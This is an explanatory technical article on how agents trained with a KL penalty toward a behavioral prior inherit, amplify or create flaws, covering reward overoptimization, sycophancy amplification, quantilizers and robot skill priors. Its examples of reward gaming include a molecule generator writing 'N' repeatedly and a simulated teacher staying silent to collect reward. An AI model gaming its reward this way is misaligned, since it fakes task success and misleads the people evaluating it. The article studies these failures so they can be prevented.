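# How fine-tuned agents inherit flaws from a behavioral prior

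## Behavioral priors, learned rewards and the penalty between them

A behavioral prior is a statistical model of past behavior, such as the motions of people steering a robot arm by remote control, the decisions in a company's logs, or the sentences on the internet. Developers of AI agents use the prior as a starting point, then train the agent by reinforcement learning, which adjusts its behavior to earn a higher score. To keep the agent close to the prior, they subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the agent's behavior departs from it. This method is standard for fine-tuning language models and common in robotics.

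The penalty keeps the agent close to everything in the prior, including its bad behaviors and gaps. *Skill Preferences* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2021), a paper on training robots with human feedback, notes that generative models fitted to demonstrations "inherit the biases of the underlying data". An agent trained to stay close to such a model can inherit those biases too.

### Policies and rewards

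A policy, written π, is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each situation. When a kitchen robot's gripper has closed on a kettle, its policy might assign 0.8 to lifting, 0.15 to sliding and 0.05 to letting go. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The policy's probability for a whole response is the product of its token probabilities. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as one attempt at a kitchen task or one conversation.

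A reward is a number that measures how well a task went. Some rewards are easy to write by hand, like one point for each kitchen chore completed. Nobody can write a rule for "a good summary", so developers fit a learned reward, r, also called a reward model, to human judgments. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that people struggled to give consistent absolute scores, so the researchers asked them to pick the best of four texts instead.

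Pairs are now the usual format. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used posts from the website Reddit, one of them by someone nervous about a first date at the beach. One candidate summary mentions the date and asks what to bring. Another adds that the pair will cycle there and that the writer is nervous. A labeler marks the better of two such candidates, and the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns many such choices into scores:

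P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two summaries have equal scores, the formula predicts an even split. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of three points means 95%. Training adjusts r to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible. The formula depends only on differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary, and Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. Wang and colleagues applied the same formula to robots by adding up r over the steps in each of two stretches of motion.

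The labels used to train learned rewards are noisy. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with each other on the best of four texts only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Stiennon and colleagues supervised their labelers closely but agreed with them on only 77% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Cloning and divergence

The usual way to build a prior is behavioral cloning. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes it as learning a mapping from the states in demonstrations to the actions the expert took. Given recordings of a robot hand opening a door, training raises the probability of each recorded finger movement in the position where it occurred. Language models learn to predict text in the same way, with tokens in place of movements. This training uses no reward, so it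 doesn't distinguish an expert's good moves from mistakes. Stiennon and colleagues add that it also doesn't distinguish serious errors, such as making up facts, from trivial ones, such as choosing the wrong synonym.

KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler) measures how far a policy π has moved from a prior π0:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(a) · log(π(a) / π0(a)), summed over actions a

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. Suppose the prior answers politely 90% of the time and rudely 10%. A policy that is always polite diverges from the prior by log(1/0.9), or 0.11 nats. A policy that is always rude diverges by log(1/0.1), or 2.3 nats. The divergence is therefore much smaller for dropping one of the prior's minor habits than for adopting something the prior rarely does. It is 13.8 nats for a policy that always gives a response with a prior probability of one in a million, and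 infinite for a policy that ever does something the prior rules out.

The KL divergence depends on the order of its two arguments. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this version, the reverse KL, heavily penalizes the new model for putting probability where the reference has little. Supervised imitation minimizes a forward KL, which penalizes a model for giving little probability to what its target does.

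### The shared objective

Put the pieces together and the training goal is:

maximize E[r] − β · KL(π‖π0)

E[r] is the expected reward under the policy, and β, the penalty weight, is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence from π0. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes β as determining how much reward is needed to justify a given departure from π0. At β = 0.5, switching completely to a response that has 10% probability under the prior incurs a penalty of 1.15 points, so the switch improves the objective only if expected reward rises by more than that. The objective has an exact solution, which reweights the prior's probabilities by the reward. Papers on robots often write α where papers on language write β.

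According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model usually receives the reward once, at the end of the response, and the penalty at each token. Some developers set a target divergence instead of a fixed penalty weight, β. In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues raised β when the policy's divergence exceeded the target and lowered it when the divergence fell below it. A stricter variant is a KL budget, which caps the total divergence over one episode.

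### Why hold the policy back at all?

A learned reward r is reliable only near the behavior it was trained on. Labelers compare texts from existing models, and the reward model has to extrapolate to score anything else. Optimizing a policy hard for high scores will lead it to texts that the reward model overrates. Ziegler and colleagues therefore wanted the penalty to keep the policy within "the range where r is valid".

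*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, measured what happens when a policy is optimized against an imperfect reward model. They used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges, trained copies on comparisons it had labeled, and optimized policies against the copies. The gold score rose at first, roughly with the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, and then fell while training continued to optimize for the copy's score.

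The safe distance from the prior grows only slowly with the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter judge and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. Under that formula, the useful budget grows with the logarithm of the data, so ten times as many comparisons support about 2.3 more nats. The derivation treats responses as independent draws from a bell curve, which real responses are not, but the formula fitted the experiments closely (R² of 97% to 99%).

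Even a perfect reward would not remove the need for a penalty. Korbak and colleagues point out that maximizing reward alone, however good the reward, ends with a model that produces only its single highest-scoring text. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the prior for qualities they never asked labelers about. In their style tasks, people judged style, and the KL penalty was there to keep the text coherent and on topic. The model takes qualities the reward does not measure from the prior, whether they are good or bad.

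### Three settings

In robotics, the prior usually covers skills, meaning short sequences of actions. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skill Priors* (Pertsch, Lee and Lim, 2020) introduced SPiRL, which learns skills from recorded motion without rewards or task labels. Its kitchen data consist of 400 sequences in which people teleoperated a simulated arm. The prior assigns each skill a probability based on the current state. For example, when the arm is holding the kettle, lifting it is more likely than a sweeping motion, and trying to open a microwave that is already open is unlikely. The robot then gathers new experience by practicing a new task. SPiRL's reward is hand-written, so the penalty serves to narrow the search. Faulty learned rewards become a concern only in later work such as *Skill Preferences*.

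In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from logged data and cannot try out actions during training. *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tucker and Nachum, 2019) considers recommendation systems and health care, where trying out a half-trained policy is costly or dangerous. The logs record situations, actions and the rewards that followed, and the prior is a clone of the policy, or mixture of policies, that produced them. The unreliable score here is the value estimate, a learned prediction of all the reward that will follow an action. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) explains that estimates for rarely logged actions are noisy, so an algorithm that always takes the highest estimate will favor actions whose values are overestimated. An agent that could explore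 would try those actions and get less reward than predicted, but an offline agent cannot discover the error.

For language models, the prior is the reference model, usually a model that developers have trained on internet text and then on examples of good responses. In the summarization work, the reference model had learned from Reddit users' own summaries. During reward training, the model being trained writes new responses, so it gathers experience of a sort. But the reward model scores those responses, and people judge them only if the developers pay for more human judgments. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback still used a KL penalty to a reference model.

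| Setting | Data | Behavioral prior | What the agent maximizes | New experience? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot skill priors | Recorded motion, no rewards | Probabilities over short action sequences | Hand-written or learned reward | Yes |
| Offline reinforcement learning | Logged actions with rewards | Clone of the logged behavior | Learned value estimates | No |
| Language model fine-tuning | Text, example responses, human comparisons | Reference model | Learned reward | New responses, but not always new human judgments |

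The mathematics these settings share comes from KL control, a branch of control theory. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016; conference version 2017) used it to fine-tune networks that generate melodies and molecules. Dialogue came later, in 2019, when Jaques and colleagues trained chatbots offline on a fixed batch of human conversations, although Lambert credits dialogue agents with the first use of such a penalty. Wu and colleagues' framework for offline learning and Ziegler and colleagues' language models also date from 2019. SPiRL followed in 2020 and *Skill Preferences* in 2021. *Skill-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Acceleration from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (2024) lists related skill methods, among them SkiLD, FIST, ASPiRe and SkiMo.

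### Four ways a prior can be wrong

One obvious flaw is over-represented behavior, where the prior does something bad too often because that behavior was too common in its training data. Wang and colleagues built a robot dataset in which half the trajectories came from a policy acting at random, and a plain clone trained on it moves erratically as a result. Wu and colleagues logged half-trained policies with noise added, so their clones learn the noise too. In language data, the Reddit summaries include poor ones, and Korbak and colleagues list offensiveness, social bias and dishonesty among the features that models pick up from text.

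A good behavior can also be missing from a prior, meaning that the prior gives it almost no probability. If every operator lifted the kettle by its handle, the prior will give almost no probability to gripping the body, even when something blocks the handle. A hospital's records may contain no patient who received the best combination of drugs, and an offline agent cannot try it. A reference model may write the right kind of proof only once in a million attempts. Under a KL penalty, any outcome that is impossible under the prior stays impossible. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, count this as a merit when the outcome is bad, but it rules out good outcomes too.

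False certainty is confidence that the data don't support. Rudner and colleagues cloned demonstrations of the door-opening hand with a standard neural network that outputs a mean action and a variance. The variance should have grown away from the demonstrations, but it collapsed to nearly zero. The penalty for differing from the prior's mean is inversely proportional to the variance, so if the standard deviation shrinks tenfold, the penalty for the same difference grows a hundredfold, and training pushes the robot towards actions that are little better than guesses. Offline training is less exposed to this problem while it runs, since it computes the penalty at logged states, but the finished policy may still reach states outside the log. The counterpart in language would be a reference model that answers an unfamiliar kind of request with one stock reply and assigns hardly any probability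 to anything else.

Misplaced probability is nearly the opposite error. An imitator that has seen limited data cannot rule out acts that its demonstrators would never commit, so it gives them a little probability, and reward training can steer the agent toward them. Cohen and colleagues had a language model play a teacher and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. The agent had a budget of 20 nats per conversation. It used some of this to switch to saying nothing, and staying silent then used almost no more. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral, which was apparently enough reward for the agent to stay silent. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who stays silent like that. Robot and offline priors have the same weakness whenever they use bell curves, which never reach zero.

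The remedies for these last two flaws conflict. A prior that spreads its probability more widely in unfamiliar situations corrects false certainty, but it also gives more probability to actions that no demonstrator would take.

### Inherited, amplified or created

A flaw in a trained agent did not necessarily come from the prior. A flaw is inherited if the prior had it and training left it in place, and amplified if training raised its rate above the prior's. Sometimes the reward creates a flaw that the prior hardly showed.

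*Sequence Tutor* has examples of all three. In melodies from its prior, 63% of notes were in excessively repeated runs. The reward penalized this, and the measured share fell almost to zero, but in one variant Jaques and colleagues could still hear repeated notes, an inherited flaw that they attributed to the prior's strong tendency to produce them. Their molecule generator drifted towards simple, carbon-heavy molecules. Carbon was already likely under the prior, and simple strings scored well on most of the reward's measures, so the reward amplified the existing tendency. The generator also learned to collect reward by writing the one-letter molecule "N" repeatedly, or endless chains of carbon. The reward created that flaw, and the researchers patched the reward.

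The practical test is to measure how often the behavior occurs in the prior and in the trained policy. The test doesn't always give a clear classification, since a finite penalty means the prior gave even a "created" behavior some probability, and the silent teacher could be classified either way. Still, the result determines where to look for a repair. Ziegler and colleagues' summarizers mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Labelers had instructions to penalize inaccuracy but none about copying, and some checked for copying as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. If the copying came from this check, cleaning the prior's training text would have done little to reduce it.

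## Calculating which flaws a penalty will pass on

The objective E[r] − β · KL(π‖π0) has an exact solution:

π*(y) = π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here y is an action or a whole response, and Z is the sum of π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over every y, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Anyone who knows how often the prior produces a flaw and how the learned reward scores it can use the formula to predict how common the flaw would be after ideal training.

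The proof takes two steps. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π0(y)) + β · log Z. Putting this in place of the reward in the objective gives, for any policy π:

E[r] − β · KL(π‖π0) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The term β · log Z is the same for every policy. KL(π‖π*) is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the best policy, and the objective for any other policy π is lower by β · KL(π‖π*).

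Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the trained policy, because dividing by Z cancels it. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so the effect of a penalty weight of 0.1 depends on the scale of the reward. Two responses with equal rewards keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the prior. If a reward model gives correct answers the same score with or without a sexist aside, ideal training leaves the aside as common among correct answers as it was before.

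### The reward as evidence

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. Bayesian updating multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by how well that possibility fits new evidence, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Here π0 is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence and π* is the updated distribution. In their example, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. At β = 1, π* is then the prior's distribution over texts, given that the text is inoffensive. The same evidence counts twice at β = 0.5 and ten times at β = 0.1.

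This reading explains why a penalized model keeps much of the prior's variety, since evidence usually shifts probability among possibilities without eliminating all but one. On the same reading, a reward model that overrates a flaw supplies false evidence for it, and a small β multiplies the weight of that evidence. Korbak and colleagues concede that their reading offers little help in choosing β.

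### A flaw that grows before it shrinks

Suppose an agent has three possible actions. Action A is good, with a prior probability of 2% and a reward of 2. Action B is a mediocre habit, with a prior probability of 90% and a reward of 1. Action C is a flaw, with a prior probability of 8% and a reward of 1.5, which is too high.

At β = 1, the prior probabilities times exp(r/β) come to 0.148 for A, 2.446 for B and 0.359 for C. These add up to 2.953, so C's new probability is 0.359/2.953, or 12%. The same arithmetic at smaller values of β gives:

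| Penalty weight β | A (good) | B (habit) | C (flaw) | Average reward | KL from prior (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior, untrained | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 1.06 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.12 | 1.11 | 0.03 |
| 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 1.54 | 1.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.002 | 0.03 | 1.98 | 3.73 |

As β falls, C first gains share from B, which has a lower reward, and later loses share to A, which has a higher one. C peaks at 23% when β is about 0.26 and returns to its original 8% only when β is about 0.13. If a developer finds the model too mediocre at β = 1 and lowers β to 0.25, the average reward rises by more than a third, but the flaw becomes nearly twice as common.

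Lowering β even more removes the flaw but can make the agent favor an action that was extremely unlikely under the prior. If we add an action D with a prior probability of one in a billion and a reward of 3, its probability at β = 0.1 is a million times its prior value but still only 0.1%. D overtakes A when β falls below about 0.06, because exp(1/β) then exceeds 20 million, the ratio of A's prior probability to D's. The switch is abrupt, with D's probability rising from 7% at β = 0.07 to 96% at β = 0.05.

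That is good if D is a correct proof that the prior almost never writes, but bad if D is nonsense that the reward model overrates. The formula contains only a prior probability and a reward, so it applies to both cases in the same way. Only a prior probability of exactly zero rules out an action at every β.

In general, an action with a higher reward becomes more likely than one that is more common in the prior when β falls below the difference in their rewards divided by the logarithm of the ratio of their prior probabilities. Because of the logarithm, making the higher-reward action rarer in the prior does little to prevent this. If D were a thousand times rarer, at one in a trillion, the threshold would fall only from 0.059 to 0.042.

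*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) applies the same formula to strategies, or whole approaches to a problem. Suppose the best strategy has a prior probability ν and leads every other strategy by at least Δ in reward. Its probability at the optimum is at least ν / (ν + (1 − ν) · exp(−Δ/β)). Without D, action A leads by 0.5, so at β = 0.1 the bound gives A a probability of at least 75%. The exact probability is 97%. A small β therefore removes good alternatives that score slightly lower, along with the flaws.

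### When a flaw becomes more common

Most real flaws are spread over many responses with different rewards. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived a test for such cases while studying sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with users' mistaken beliefs. Let g(y) be 1 for a response with the flaw and 0 for any other. Then:

(flaw's rate under π*) − (flaw's rate under π0) = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

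The covariance is taken over responses drawn from the prior, and it is positive when flawed responses have a higher average exp(r/β) than the rest. Z is always positive, so the flaw's rate rises exactly when the covariance is positive. The proof starts from the flaw's rate under π*, which is the prior's average of g · exp(r/β) divided by Z, where Z is the prior's average of exp(r/β). Subtracting the prior's average of g leaves the covariance divided by Z.

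Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of the penalty weight, so a larger β in their paper means a weaker penalty.

In the three-action example at β = 1, exp(r/β) is 4.5 for C and averages 3.0 over the prior, so C becomes more common than it was in the prior. At β = 0.1, it is 3.3 million for C and averages 10 million, so C becomes rarer.

A companion result shows that, as 1/β increases, the flaw's rate changes in proportion to its covariance with the plain reward under the current policy, so the sign of the covariance gives the direction of change. C becomes more common while its reward of 1.5 is above the policy's average, and its rate peaks when the average reaches 1.5. As that average increases, a flaw must have a higher reward for its rate to keep rising.

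When the penalty is strong, the test reduces to comparing mean rewards, and the flaw grows if flawed responses have the higher mean. This is easy to measure, but it can give the wrong answer when the penalty is weaker, because the exponential gives most weight to the highest scores. Shapira and colleagues construct a case where weakening the penalty reverses the direction of change. In a version of that case, polite replies always score 1. Rude replies score 0, except that one in a hundred is a witty insult and scores 3. Rude replies average 0.03, so rudeness declines under a strong penalty. Once β is below about 0.44, the weight on the witty insults more than makes up for the other rude replies' low scores, and rudeness becomes more common than in the prior.

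Shapira and colleagues also note that the change in a flaw's rate is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the flaw's rate in the prior. They conclude that a prior that gives the right answer a high probability effectively prevents amplification. That holds when differences in reward are modest compared with β, but it fails for action D. D's p(1 − p) is one in a billion, yet D reaches 96% at β = 0.05, because the formula multiplies p(1 − p) by a difference in exponentiated rewards that can be as large as p(1 − p) is small.

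An auditor can apply the covariance test before training by drawing a few thousand responses from the prior, labeling the flawed ones, scoring every response and weighting each by exp(r/β). This works for a flaw like C but not for D, which a few thousand draws will almost certainly miss. The estimate also becomes noisier as β falls, because it then depends on a handful of top-scoring responses.

Best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, has a similar identity, with N · U^(N−1) in place of exp(r/β). Here U is the share of the prior's responses that score no higher than the one in question. Only the ranking matters, so C's narrow lead over B has the same effect as a wide one would. With actions A to C, the method returns C whenever the draws include C and no A, which happens with probability 0.98^N − 0.90^N. This probability is 55% at N = 20, more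 than double C's peak under the KL penalty, and still 13% at N = 100.

### What a KL budget allows

Sometimes nobody knows how the reward model scores a dangerous act, or whether it has ever scored one. A bound that leaves out the reward is then useful. Let E be any event, such as leaking a password. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the divergence into two parts: the divergence between the two policies' probabilities of E, and a remainder for differences within E and within everything else. The remainder is never negative, so:

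KL(π‖π0) ≥ π(E) · log(π(E)/π0(E)) + (1 − π(E)) · log((1 − π(E))/(1 − π0(E)))

The terms π(E) · log π(E) and (1 − π(E)) · log(1 − π(E)) together are never below −log 2. The term with log(1/(1 − π0(E))) is never negative, so dropping it keeps the inequality true. Rearranging gives:

π(E) ≤ (KL + log 2) / log(1/π0(E))

If an event E has a prior probability of one in a million, a budget of 1 nat lets a policy raise that probability to at most about 12%, and a budget of 10 nats to about 77%. Solving the longer inequality gives slightly tighter limits of 9.5% and 76%. A policy can reach these tighter limits by moving probability onto E without changing the relative probabilities within E or among all other responses. The silent teacher in Cohen and colleagues' experiment is an example of reward training using its budget on unusual behavior.

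The short formula is too loose to be useful for small budgets. Even at a divergence of zero, when the policy is identical to the prior, it gives an upper bound of 5% on the probability of the one-in-a-million event. By the longer inequality, keeping that probability below 1% requires a budget of at most about 0.08 nats.

The penalty weight β also limits divergence. Any policy that scores better than the prior on the full objective has a divergence of at most its gain in reward divided by β. At β = 0.1, a gain of one point permits up to 10 nats, which could raise the probability of the one-in-a-million event to 76%. An average over prompts can hide large divergences on a few of them. For example, an average of 0.1 nats could mean 10 nats on one prompt in a hundred and no change on the rest.

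### Quantilizers

A different kind of limit protects much better against rare events. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, which ranks the prior's actions by score and picks randomly from the top fraction q, in proportion to each action's probability under the prior. No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the prior. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer's expected harm is at most ten times the prior's if it uses the top 10%, and at most a hundred times if it uses the top 1%.

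The one-in-a-million event can therefore reach a probability of at most one in 100,000 under a top-10% quantilizer. Such a quantilizer diverges from the prior by at most log 10, or 2.3 nats, but a KL budget of 2.3 nats would let the same event reach 20%. The quantilizer limits the ratio between the policy's probability and the prior's for every action, while KL limits only the average of the log ratio, so a policy can have an enormous ratio on one action if it stays close to the prior elsewhere.

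The quantilizer can be worse for common flaws. In the four-action example, the top 10% consists of D, A and C, so the quantilizer picks C 80% of the time, which is ten times C's prior rate and the maximum the guarantee permits. A top-2% quantilizer would almost always pick A.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the conditions under which the guarantee is the best available. The reward may overrate actions without limit, but it must not underrate them by more than a fixed amount, and the prior's actions must do little hidden harm on average. If the reward can be wrong without limit in both directions, only imitating the prior carries any guarantee. MIRI adds that quantilizers do badly in repeated games, because ten consecutive choices from the top 10% can make a particular sequence of actions up to ten billion times as likely as it was under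 the prior.

Carey also tested approximate quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, although the real aim was to keep moving. The quantilizers imitated only the highest-scoring human demonstrations. They beat agents that maximized the flawed reward on all three tasks. Only one quantilizer, on the hopping task, did clearly better than plain imitation of all the demonstrations, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. The experiments are a weak test of the theory because its guarantee applied to only one of the three tasks, a pinball game.

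### Reversing the divergence

Some developers reverse the divergence and penalize KL(π0‖π), which is large when the policy stops doing things that the prior often does. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the optimum for both directions. For the reversed penalty, it is:

π(y) = β · π0(y) / (λ − r(y))

The constant λ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and it must be greater than the highest reward. The prior's flaws shrink far more slowly with a fraction in place of the exponential. Suppose a grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the prior is right 2% of the time. At β = 0.1, the optimum is wrong 0.2% of the time under the usual penalty and about 10% of the time under the reversed penalty. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* proves that some errors remain under either penalty, however small β is.

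The reversed penalty also fails to keep out rare actions. KL(π0‖π) weights each action by its prior probability, so making a very rare action much more likely raises the penalty almost entirely by taking probability from other actions. Even an action with a prior probability of zero can appear. At β = 1, with all four actions available, D's probability is 48% under the reversed penalty, compared with about seven in a billion under the usual one.

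Experiments have produced conflicting results on which direction works better. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports better results on mathematics with KL(π‖π0), and suggests that the reversed penalty keeps answers too random. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) reports the opposite, but its comparison distribution was a roughly filtered version of the current policy, so a looser constraint may have helped. Both papers compare training performance on verifiable tasks, which is weak evidence about inherited flaws.

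An auditor should also check which direction of the KL divergence the code penalizes. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, estimates the divergence at each token as ρ − log ρ − 1, where ρ = π0/π. Averaged over tokens sampled from the policy, this estimate equals KL(π‖π0), as intended. But training differentiates the estimate token by token, and the average of those gradients is the gradient of KL(π0‖π). The penalty therefore pushes against any token with a strength of at most β, however improbable the token was under the prior. A correct penalty on KL(π‖π0) would push with a strength of β · log(1/ρ), which is more than 20β if the policy has switched entirely to D.

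*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) finds that several such implementations do not produce the intended gradient. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, find that GRPO's penalty also wrongly omits the weight that would correct for the difference between the current policy and the earlier version that generated the tokens.

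### Penalizing only what the prior rules out

A support penalty forbids actions whose prior probability is below some threshold and allows the rest. Its optimum is the allowed action with the highest reward. Carey notes that a quantilizer approaches the same result as q shrinks to zero. Such a penalty removes every lower-scoring habit, and the threshold determines which action remains. The agent always chooses A if the threshold is 0.1%, but always chooses D if any probability above zero is enough.

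The table compares the methods with all four actions available.

| Method | A (good) | B (habit) | C (flaw) | D (rare) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior, untrained | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.08 | one in a billion |
| KL(π‖π0), β = 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.23 | about one in a million |
| KL(π0‖π), β = 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| Top-10% quantilizer | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 | one in 100 million |
| Support only, no threshold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

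### Stopping before the optimum

Real training runs end before they reach π*. For a flaw like C, stopping early can be worse than either not training or training to the end. An idealized algorithm that takes many small steps, each close to the last in KL, starts at the prior and passes through the optimum for each larger β before it reaches the optimum for its own. A run at β = 0.1 would pass through a policy with 23% C on its way to 3%. At that point the run has made nearly two thirds of its possible improvement on the objective, so the training curve would look healthy.

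The formula can be wrong about rare actions, because training can reinforce only what it samples. A run that draws a million responses from the prior has about one chance in a thousand of drawing D. In practice D may never appear, although the formula gives it a probability of 96% at β = 0.05. Training can still reach a rare action if it can approach it gradually. A response with a probability of one in a billion might consist of nine tokens, each with a probability of one in ten. If the reward rises with each correct token, training can make the tokens likely one at a time.

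Neural networks add errors of their own, because changing their behavior in one situation also changes it in others. Korbak and colleagues point out that a network may be unable to represent π*, and they distinguish choosing the wrong target from failing to reach it. Comparing how often a trained model shows a flaw with the rate π* predicts helps to tell these failures apart. If the two rates are about equal, longer training will not remove the flaw, and the developer has to change the prior, the reward or β. If they are far apart, the more likely cause is the optimization or too small a sample from the prior.

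The probability bound holds whether or not training reached the optimum, so an auditor can apply it to any saved version of the policy whose divergence from the prior they can measure.

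## Extracting a skill prior for a robot

The calculations so far began with a short list of actions and their probabilities. A robot's developers instead start with recordings of motion. They have to decide what counts as an action, fit a model of which actions are likely in each state, and then train with a penalty. A flaw in the recordings can get in at any of these steps, and the repair depends on which step.

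### From recordings to skills

SPiRL, the method of Pertsch and colleagues, cuts the recordings into short stretches of equal length and treats each stretch as a skill. *Skill Preferences* reuses SPiRL's settings, with ten time steps per skill. The kitchen robot takes nine motor commands per time step, seven for the joints and two for the gripper, so one skill consists of 90 numbers.

Two neural networks then learn to compress the skills. An encoder turns each stretch into a code, z, of ten numbers, and a decoder turns the code back into motor commands. Training minimizes the squared difference between the recorded commands and the decoded ones. A second term in the loss keeps the codes close to a standard bell curve, so a random draw from that curve decodes to a plausible motion.

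The skill prior is a third network that takes the current state and outputs a bell curve over codes. Training fits this curve to the skills that followed similar states in the recordings. Pertsch and colleagues minimize KL(encoder‖prior), the forward KL used in supervised imitation, so the prior covers the clumsy skills in the recordings along with the good ones. A single bell curve that covers two different skills also covers the codes between them, which may decode to motions nobody recorded. Pertsch and colleagues found that bell curves worked as well as more flexible distributions.

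Reward training comes last. A new policy picks a code, the decoder runs the motion for its full length, and the policy picks again. The objective is the usual one, with codes in place of actions:

maximize E[Σ (r − α · KL(π(z|s)‖p(z|s)))]

Here p is the skill prior, s is the state, and r is the reward earned over the whole skill. An automatic rule adjusts α to keep the divergence near a target. The paper's pseudocode prints this rule with its sign reversed, but the derivation in the appendix has the correct sign. The target was 1 nat per decision for a maze task and 5 nats for the robot arms. Five nats is a loose limit, because by the probability bound given earlier, it would let the policy pick a one-in-a-million skill 41% of the time.

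With all these parts, the simulated arm learned to open a microwave, move a kettle, turn on a burner and switch on a light. It completed two of the four tasks when the prior covered single time steps instead of skills, and only one when it had skills but no skill prior. Pertsch and colleagues also tried starting the policy at the prior and then dropping the penalty. Learning became much slower, because the training algorithm's standard bonus for random behavior quickly drove the policy away from the prior.

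### What the decoder rules out and what the penalty discourages

Reward training changes the policy that picks codes but leaves the decoder unchanged. The policy can pick only codes between −2 and 2 in each dimension. If none of these codes decodes to a particular motion, the robot cannot perform it, whatever the reward and even at α = 0. If every operator in the recordings lifted the kettle by its handle, the decoder may have no code for gripping the kettle's body. A flaw in the recorded motions can be equally hard to remove. If the recorded arm always jerked as its gripper closed, every decoded grasp may include the jerk.

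The penalty discourages the robot from choosing some codes in some states, so it seldom tries the motions they produce, even though it could perform them. A larger reward or a smaller α can overcome this, provided the robot tries a motion often enough to earn the reward.

An auditor can tell whether the decoder or the penalty is the obstacle by recording the wanted motion, encoding it and decoding it. If the decoded motion is far from the recording, and a direct search over codes finds nothing closer, the decoder is the obstacle, and only retraining it on new recordings will help. If the decoded motion is right but its code is very unlikely under the skill prior, the penalty is the obstacle.

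Pertsch and colleagues tested the effect of bad recordings by mixing random motion into the data for a block-stacking task. The robot stacked 3.5 blocks on average with clean data, 2.0 when half the data was random and 1.0 when three quarters was. The best alternative method averaged 1.5 with clean data. In the maze, they replaced the expert recordings with those of a mediocre clone that hit the walls 2.5 times per run. The agent explored less widely but still learned to reach the goal every time. They didn't measure the agent's collisions, so the result doesn't show whether it also learned to hit walls.

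### An invertible prior

*Parrot* (Singh, Liu and colleagues, 2020) removed the decoder's limit. Its prior is a normalizing flow, a neural network that computes an invertible function. Given a camera image, the flow maps each point of a standard bell curve to a motor command. The agent picks the point, at first by drawing randomly from the curve. Because the function is invertible, every command corresponds to some point, so the agent keeps full control of the arm. The prior works on single time steps and has no KL penalty toward the recorded behavior; instead, the map makes that behavior easy to find.

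The prior also makes unrecorded behavior hard to find. If the needed command corresponds to a point six standard deviations from the center, an untrained policy draws a point that far out in that direction about once in a billion tries. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that commands absent from the data can become very improbable, and one of their experiments shows the effect. With a prior trained only on grasping, the robot almost never succeeded at picking objects up and placing them elsewhere, probably because placing requires opening the gripper, which was not in the prior's training data. A prior trained on picking and placing worked well for grasping.

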